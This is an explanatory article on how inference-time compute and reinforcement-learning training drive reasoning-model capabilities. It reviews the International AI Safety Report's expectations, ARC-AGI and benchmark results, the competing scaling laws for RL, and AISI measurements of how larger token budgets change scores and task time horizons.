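# How far inference-time compute and reasoning models will push AI capabilities

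## What the 2025 report said about o1 and o3

Inference scaling means improving an AI model's performance by letting it use more computing power while it works on a task. For most of the past decade, developers instead improved their models by spending more on training. That changed with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of one, o1, in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, that December.

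A month later, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI capabilities and risks that governments had agreed to support at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), took the o3 results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even speed up, and named inference scaling as a reason. Whether that expectation was sound depends on how these models turn computing power into answers.

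### Tokens, chains of thought and the three places compute goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. To write each token, the model passes the text so far through layers of numerical weights and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each token needs its own pass, writing 10,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as writing 100.

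A model's size largely determines how much computation it does per token, however hard the question is. A model that answers immediately can use only that limited computation. If it first writes a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning before an answer), each step becomes input for the next, so the model can break a problem into parts, keep partial results and correct earlier mistakes.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the survey, illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" first and then produced a justification for each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model worked through the lines before answering. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, ruled out the pencil and the candle because they have little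 to do with height or drowning, and answered "coffee bean".

Users had been getting some of this benefit since 2022 by telling ordinary models to think step by step. The programmer Simon Willison describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. o1 added training with reinforcement learning, which, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), taught it to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

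A developer can use compute at three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which follows pre-training, it attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Both kinds of training change the model's weights. At inference, the finished model uses compute to produce tokens for a particular task.

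A system can use inference compute for one long attempt (serial scaling) or for many separate attempts whose results it combines (parallel scaling). OpenAI's launch figures for o1 show how much combining attempts can add. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Its score rose to 83% when the system took the majority answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

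Voting across 64 attempts raised o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting picks the most common answer, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Parallel scaling works best when there is a way to recognise a correct answer. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when it was allowed 10,000.

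The 2025 survey gives scores on the mathematics qualifying exam of 83% for o1 and 13% for GPT-4o. These figures match OpenAI's results for a vote among 64 attempts, so part of o1's 83% comes from parallel scaling. The gap is still very large with a single attempt.

### The main text and the Chair's note

Writing closed on 5 December 2024, so the main text covers o1 but not o3. Bengio and the writing team called o1's approach a "potentially more effective" way to scale, one that might overcome earlier limits or replace larger training runs if those stopped producing gains. They cited two studies in which capability rose roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. They suggested that using more compute per problem might be a general way to improve existing models, especially in science and technology, but noted that it costs money.

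The team's main doubt was whether training methods like o1's would work where answers are hard to check. o1 had improved largely by learning from its own chains of thought, as training separated those that led to success from those that failed. That works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The team gave the example of medical research, where verifying a single result may take months or years of experiments.

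The report also gave evidence that the models' reasoning was fragile. Inserting irrelevant sentences into primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%. Error rates also grew faster with the number of reasoning steps than they would if each step had the same chance of error. Even with a constant 1% chance of error per step, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error. Long chains of thought are therefore useful only if the model catches many of its own mistakes, which OpenAI said o1 had learned to do.

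After o3 arrived, Bengio added a Chair's note before publication. He reported that o3 had far outperformed earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that many experts had until recently thought its result on one of these tests was out of reach. He also mentioned R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and warned that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about o3's abilities in real-world work.

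Three expectations in the note are open to testing:

1. Progress may stay fast or accelerate. Flat scores on hard tests, or no growth in the length of task that models can complete, would count against this.
2. Inference scaling may help overcome earlier limits. Gains confined to mathematics and code would support only a narrow version of this claim.
3. Researchers may bring down the higher running costs, as the note took R1 to show they were already doing. The thing to watch is the price of reaching a fixed score.

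Bengio hedged all three, so none of them can fail outright. They can still turn out more or less right, and in different degrees.

### How to read a logarithmic chart

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against the compute spent on RL training and one against inference compute. In both, the dots climb in something close to a straight line. The horizontal axis, however, is logarithmic. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds the same amount; on a logarithmic one each step multiplies by the same factor, usually ten. A straight line on such a chart means

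score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose *b* is 10 and a model scores 50% with one unit of compute. Reaching 60% takes 10 units, 70% takes 100 and 80% takes 1,000. The line looks like steady progress, but each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

The philosopher Toby Ord thought many people had missed this. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he pointed out that an exponential rise in compute is typical of brute force. *Large Language Monkeys* had run ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer, and its results also looked fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI's charts did not show by how much because their compute axis had no numbers.

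### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The abstract reasoning test in Bengio's note was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for language models. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for o3 on 100 semi-private tasks at two levels of compute:

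| Setting | Attempts per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize revised in December 2025 using the price of o3-pro, a later model. People solved the same kind of task for about $5.

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both rows, so the extra 12 points came from making more attempts of the same average length. This took 172 times the compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held, the next 5 points would cost about $46,000 a task, but two data points are weak evidence for a trend, and no score can exceed 100%.

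ARC Prize argued that o3's scores did not come from brute force alone, because no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to that level. Ord's Forethought essay is more cautious. Nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, and o3's high-compute setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Still, o3 achieved most of its high-compute score at the low-compute setting, with only six attempts per task. This suggests that training contributed more to the score than repeated attempts did, even if some unknown part of that training was practice on the test's own format.

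OpenAI's o3 also did well on FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred advanced mathematics problems. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the model solved 25.2% of them, well above the previous best.

Ord expected the ARC-AGI result to stay uneconomic for years. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year and chips became 1.4 times cheaper, costs would fall about fourfold annually, and a thousandfold reduction would take around five years. That projection now looks too slow. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* compared the new model's cost with the roughly $4,500 per task of a year earlier and called the efficiency gains stark.

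By late 2026 the puzzles no longer distinguished the best models from one another. ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-6.2, tested in November, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had thought o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

Scores on that last test rose very quickly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize began reporting both conditions only with this model, so 62.7% is the safer figure to compare with July's.

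In the same tests, more reasoning sometimes cost less. With the notes-only software, raising the effort setting (which controls how much a model reasons) from low to maximum lifted Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the cost of the whole run fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. This is probably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves. However, Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort. Preserving the model's earlier reasoning mattered more than the effort setting, since every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9% when the software did this.

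More typically, a model's scores level off as its reasoning time grows, according to the notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra's result general intelligence because the games, unlike much real work, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

### What the later editions concluded

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first Key Update, a short supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*. They attributed many of the year's biggest gains to RL training and greater inference compute, whereas earlier advances had come mainly from larger models. But pre-training had not stopped, and the four largest training runs to date had all produced models published in 2025, so it is hard to credit the gains to reasoning alone.

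The gains were large. Several models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and in a year the length of software tasks that the best models could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours of human work. But Bengio and colleagues also cited one study in which reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even with adequate compute, and another in which performance dropped by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

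The second full edition came out in February 2026. By then many developers were using inference scaling, and Bengio and colleagues judged the past year's developments largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in the first edition. They found particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. But most of the evidence about reasoning techniques still came from mathematics and programming, and experts disagreed about how far the gains would carry over to fields such as law. The doubt in the 2025 main text about work whose results are hard to check was still unresolved thirteen months later. In one of the 2026 edition's scenarios for 2030, progress slows partly because reasoning systems generalise less well than their developers hoped.

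## How models are trained to reason and how far that training can grow

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version of RL training in detail. They trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, by repeating one loop more than 7,000 times:

1. The software draws 48 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each problem, writing up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before its solution.
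3. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software subtracts the average reward for the 16 attempts from the reward for each one.
5. An update to the weights makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL training therefore needs problems the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

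The reward depends on the answer and not on how the model reached it. An update reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including passages where the model checked a step or dropped a bad approach. If attempts with such passages succeed more often, the model writes more such passages and its chains of thought get longer. Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong attempts by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning, because runaway lengths made training unstable and inefficient.

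It is less clear whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL training on mathematics. Over up to 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may not have been new, since 16 attempts can easily miss one that the original model rarely used.

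Training often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that either pattern could result from the model shifting its preference among strategies it already had.

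### Why RL teaches so little per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from pre-training and from RL. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits of information per token for most of the process. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole attempt yields at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. With attempts of over 10,000 tokens, this comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

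These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit of information, and that learning that a method works may be far more valuable than learning the exact wording of a forum comment. He guesses that RL teaches narrow skills deeply but transfers less to other subjects than pre-training did.

RL also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because most of the work is generating text, so the same amount of computation takes more chip time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training.

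### How large the first step was

The first round of RL training produced large gains for little extra compute. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores for OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. They thought reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

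The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For Anthropic's Claude models, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. The ninefold figure also includes the benefit of o1's longer thinking, so it doesn't measure the effect of RL training alone.

The gains were broader than one might expect from Ord's argument about narrow learning. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI could check showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Gains were small in guessing where a photograph was taken and in writing fiction. However, benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers, so a survey of them will tend to make reasoning models look better than they are.

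### The capabilities index since o1

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had set a record on release. The record rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models it rose by 14 points a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

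The latest scores show no slowdown. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166, about where the trend line stood in September. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line projected 168 for November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range.

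Some of that jump may come from a change in measurement, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a new statistical method for the index from 4 November. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the index's top two models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. A faster trend after o1 fits the idea that reasoning caused it, but the timing can't establish the cause because greater inference compute, heavier RL training and the writing of reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of one another. The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming,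 which developers had targeted. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five submissions allowed, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the index's acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI also has no proper comparison group after early 2025, because it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The steeper trend for reasoning models therefore also reflects other improvements developers made in those years, such as those in data, algorithms and pre-training.

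### The forecast that RL growth would slow

An OpenAI chart suggested that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which had come out only four months earlier. In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that growth at this pace would probably bring RL compute up to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and that it could then grow no faster than total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

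Suppose RL compute starts at 1% of the largest training runs and grows tenfold every four months, while those runs grow fourfold a year. After ten months, RL compute has grown about 316-fold and the largest runs about 3.2-fold, which closes the initial hundredfold gap.

It was hard to know how large RL training was to begin with. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage cost about 20% as much as pre-training the base model for DeepSeek's R1, and under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. Epoch AI's Josh You also saw other possible limits. Developers might run out of suitable problems, the skills might not carry over to fields outside mathematics and code, and the experiments needed to find a good training method might cost more than the final run.

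RL compute seems to have caught up with pre-training compute roughly on schedule, at least at one company. Ord noted in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that xAI had launched Grok 4 that July with a chart suggesting it had spent about as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that the labs were still intent on scaling RL compute and credited it with major capability gains. Digital Applied's marketing article *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed spending more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model.

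Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling it further increases total training compute much more. When RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to the total. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The leading labs can still expand their compute quickly for a while because they are taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, their growing share could tie their growth more closely to the rate of chip production.

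Josh You had added that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute caught up. The index shows no sign of this so far. Either the labs have found gains elsewhere, perhaps in better algorithms and training tasks, or RL compute has kept growing faster than outsiders can see. Leading developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which.

### Two laws for the returns to RL

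How much a further tenfold increase would buy depends on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues propose an S-shaped one, a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL training.
- R(C) is the average share of attempts that succeed, on problems held back from training, after that much compute.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows.
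- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, scores 40% at Cmid. Ten times as much compute brings it to about 56%, and a hundred times as much to just under 60%. Past the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by much less than the one before.

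The law made accurate predictions in its first tests. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and it stayed accurate up to 45,000.

They also found that the ceiling, A, depends on the training method. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small scale were worse at large scale. A plateau in one training run is therefore weak evidence that RL has reached a limit.

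The alternative is log-linear, the familiar straight line on a logarithmic chart, and has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + Blin × log(C / Cref)

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, Cref, and Blin is the slope of the line. Near the middle of an S-curve, the two formulas give almost the same line, and Cheng and colleagues found that both fitted their data very closely. They then extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. Scores in the run using only mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. Scores in the run using mathematics and code flattened out on average, as the sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated them. Both formulas predicted scores well on mathematics tests but were less reliable on coding and planning.

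These tests extend the curves by a factor of about two or three, but the argument about the future of RL concerns factors of ten, a hundred or more, where the two laws' predictions diverge.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion about scaling RL from OpenAI's two o1 charts. Both charts seem to cover a hundredfold range of compute. Across that range, more inference compute raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so by this estimate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute (10,000 times more) instead of two in inference compute (100 times more).

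Two other charts gave the rule some support. One, a training curve from the o3 launch, showed accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The other showed that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL compute. Ord concluded that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute remained.

The second argument concerns the source of reasoning models' gains. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with its presumed base, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it, which gives the gain from training at equal length. The rest of the improvement came as the reasoning model used more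 tokens, up to 30 times as many on MATH level 5, a set of hard school competition problems.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The comparison of slopes is the weaker of the two arguments. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on axes without numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best method as with a common older one, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. A slope twice as steep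 would halve the number of tenfold steps and turn Ord's 10,000 into 100, so the rule is very sensitive to this objection.

The split of the gains between training and longer reasoning rests on better data, but it depends on what counts as a gain from training. Ho and Berg studied the same two Claude models and found a roughly even split. They credited training with all the gains the newer model showed with extended thinking switched off. But even then, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord counted the benefit of those extra tokens as longer reasoning. Ord's accounting is more precise for estimating what the improvement costs per use.

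However, users could not have had the 28 points without RL, because training made the long chains useful. Epoch AI accepts that RL gains come largely through longer outputs, but says RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. The split also covers only one early model, and Ord notes that outsiders lack the data to repeat the analysis for later generations. The continued rise of the index doesn't settle the matter either, since newer models may be scoring higher partly because they use more tokens.

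### Exchange rates between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could reach the same score with about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute at inference, though their work was not specifically about reasoning models. Ord cites two estimates in the middle of this range, in which about 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. Combined with the rule from the o1 charts, this would mean that RL compute has to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. All the doubts about the charts also apply to that figure.

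*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the exchange rate between training and inference compute on recent models, to see whether limits on training compute would still restrain what AI can do. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.2 orders, which is still within the earlier range.

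The comparison is in tokens rather than compute. If the models with less training were also smaller, each of their tokens took less compute to produce, and the exchange rate in compute was more favourable to inference than 14 to 1. The figures also come from averages over the best models in each group, and those models differ in many ways besides training compute.

The rate at which extra tokens can substitute for training compute varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools while helping customers, the smaller model gained more. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.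 Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens, so past that point a developer who wants a better result has to train a better model.

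## What more compute per task buys

How soon a model stops benefiting from extra tokens depends heavily on the task, and newer models keep benefiting up to much larger token counts. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt.

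Six of the models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, took the five tests outside cyber security. These six were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The other two tests used data that AISI had already collected from 71 short hacking challenges and from The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps.

These budgets far exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer, and in the other half it told the model whether the answer was right. A separate model ended the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

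| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
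| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are imprecise. Both have margins of error of at least 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath score is based on only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points.

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of more compute, because published tests already allow up to 7.3 million tokens and AISI raised that limit by only about a third. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. By that measure, TerminalBench improves nearly as fast as FrontierMath, though the figure is rough because the range is so short. All six models were still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely improve on either measure, and on HealthBench every model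 levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a gain of about 25% on the two software tests. That gain is measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens, well below the highest token limits in published tests, so it doesn't contradict the table.

These scores overstate the models' abilities, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model then submitted a wrong one. In ordinary use, a person has to rely on one answer and often can't tell which of several is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions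 recovered much of the loss on some tests.

### Feedback and separate attempts

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five tests, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model which answers were wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three tests.

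How the attempts ended helps to explain this. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on the exam stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. When nothing indicates that an answer is wrong, little prompts the model to try another. With feedback, it kept searching, and scores rose for about 13 submissions, most of them short. Some of this is probably closer to guessing than to reasoning, and few people with an expert question have someone available to mark a dozen answers. Such feedback is realistic in programming, where the model can run its code to check whether it works.

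McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem needs a lot of work before it makes progress. Ten short attempts overtook one long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Newer models gain less from splitting, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

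### What newer models do with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three ways a newer model can improve. Reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two separate attempts, which screens out lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few tokens it writes to solve one of those tasks.

Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short hacking challenges, the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. Reliability rose on every test except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four tests, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So newer models mainly use a large budget to solve tasks their predecessors couldn't solve, or couldn't solve reliably, and they save tokens on fewer tests.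 But AISI says they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

In hacking, models seem to have only recently become able to use large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models levelled off early until late 2025 because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt.

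### From scores to hours of work

A model's time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score, which depends on which tasks the testers chose. The horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Researchers often use a 50% success rate, but AISI's July results use 80%, which gives shorter horizons.

For the best models on AISI's short hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold. If the two are related by a power law, the exponent is

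log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65,

so the horizon grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.65. Doubling the budget then lengthens the horizon by a little under 60%, and doubling the horizon takes nearly three times the budget. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range, which gives an exponent of 0.60. Each of these figures comes from only two estimates, and the rate could change beyond 50 million tokens.

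The amount of compute also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

A low token limit distorts the trend because long tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, or a little more slowly. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

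This complicates the idea that AI progress is being bought with ever more inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs: models are doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and models are using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. AISI's figures allow a rough split. A limit of 2.5 million tokens for a 2-hour task is 1.25 million per hour of human work, while 50 million for a 14-hour task is about 3.6 million. Of the 20-fold increase, a factor of 7 goes with longer tasks and a factor of nearly 3 with more tokens per hour of work. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to people. (These are limits, and many attempts use less.)

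### Why the total rises smoothly

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to a model's success rate in hacking. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues show in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that this smooth total is better understood through individual tasks than as a slight improvement on every task. The number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task falls in a fairly narrow range. With fewer tokens than that it nearly always fails, and with more it nearly always succeeds.

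Suppose a test has nine tasks. Three become solvable between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, three between 1 and 10 million, and three between 10 and 100 million. The total score rises by about 33 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the budget, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Yet for any one task, most of the extra compute makes no difference. The slope depends on how the tasks are spread over the range as well as on the model, and the line goes flat when a larger budget makes no more tasks solvable.

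When a model makes repeated independent attempts, each with the same small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the chance of success rises over a narrower range of token use when the model spends its tokens on one continuous attempt, so they treat serial scaling as a separate phenomenon.

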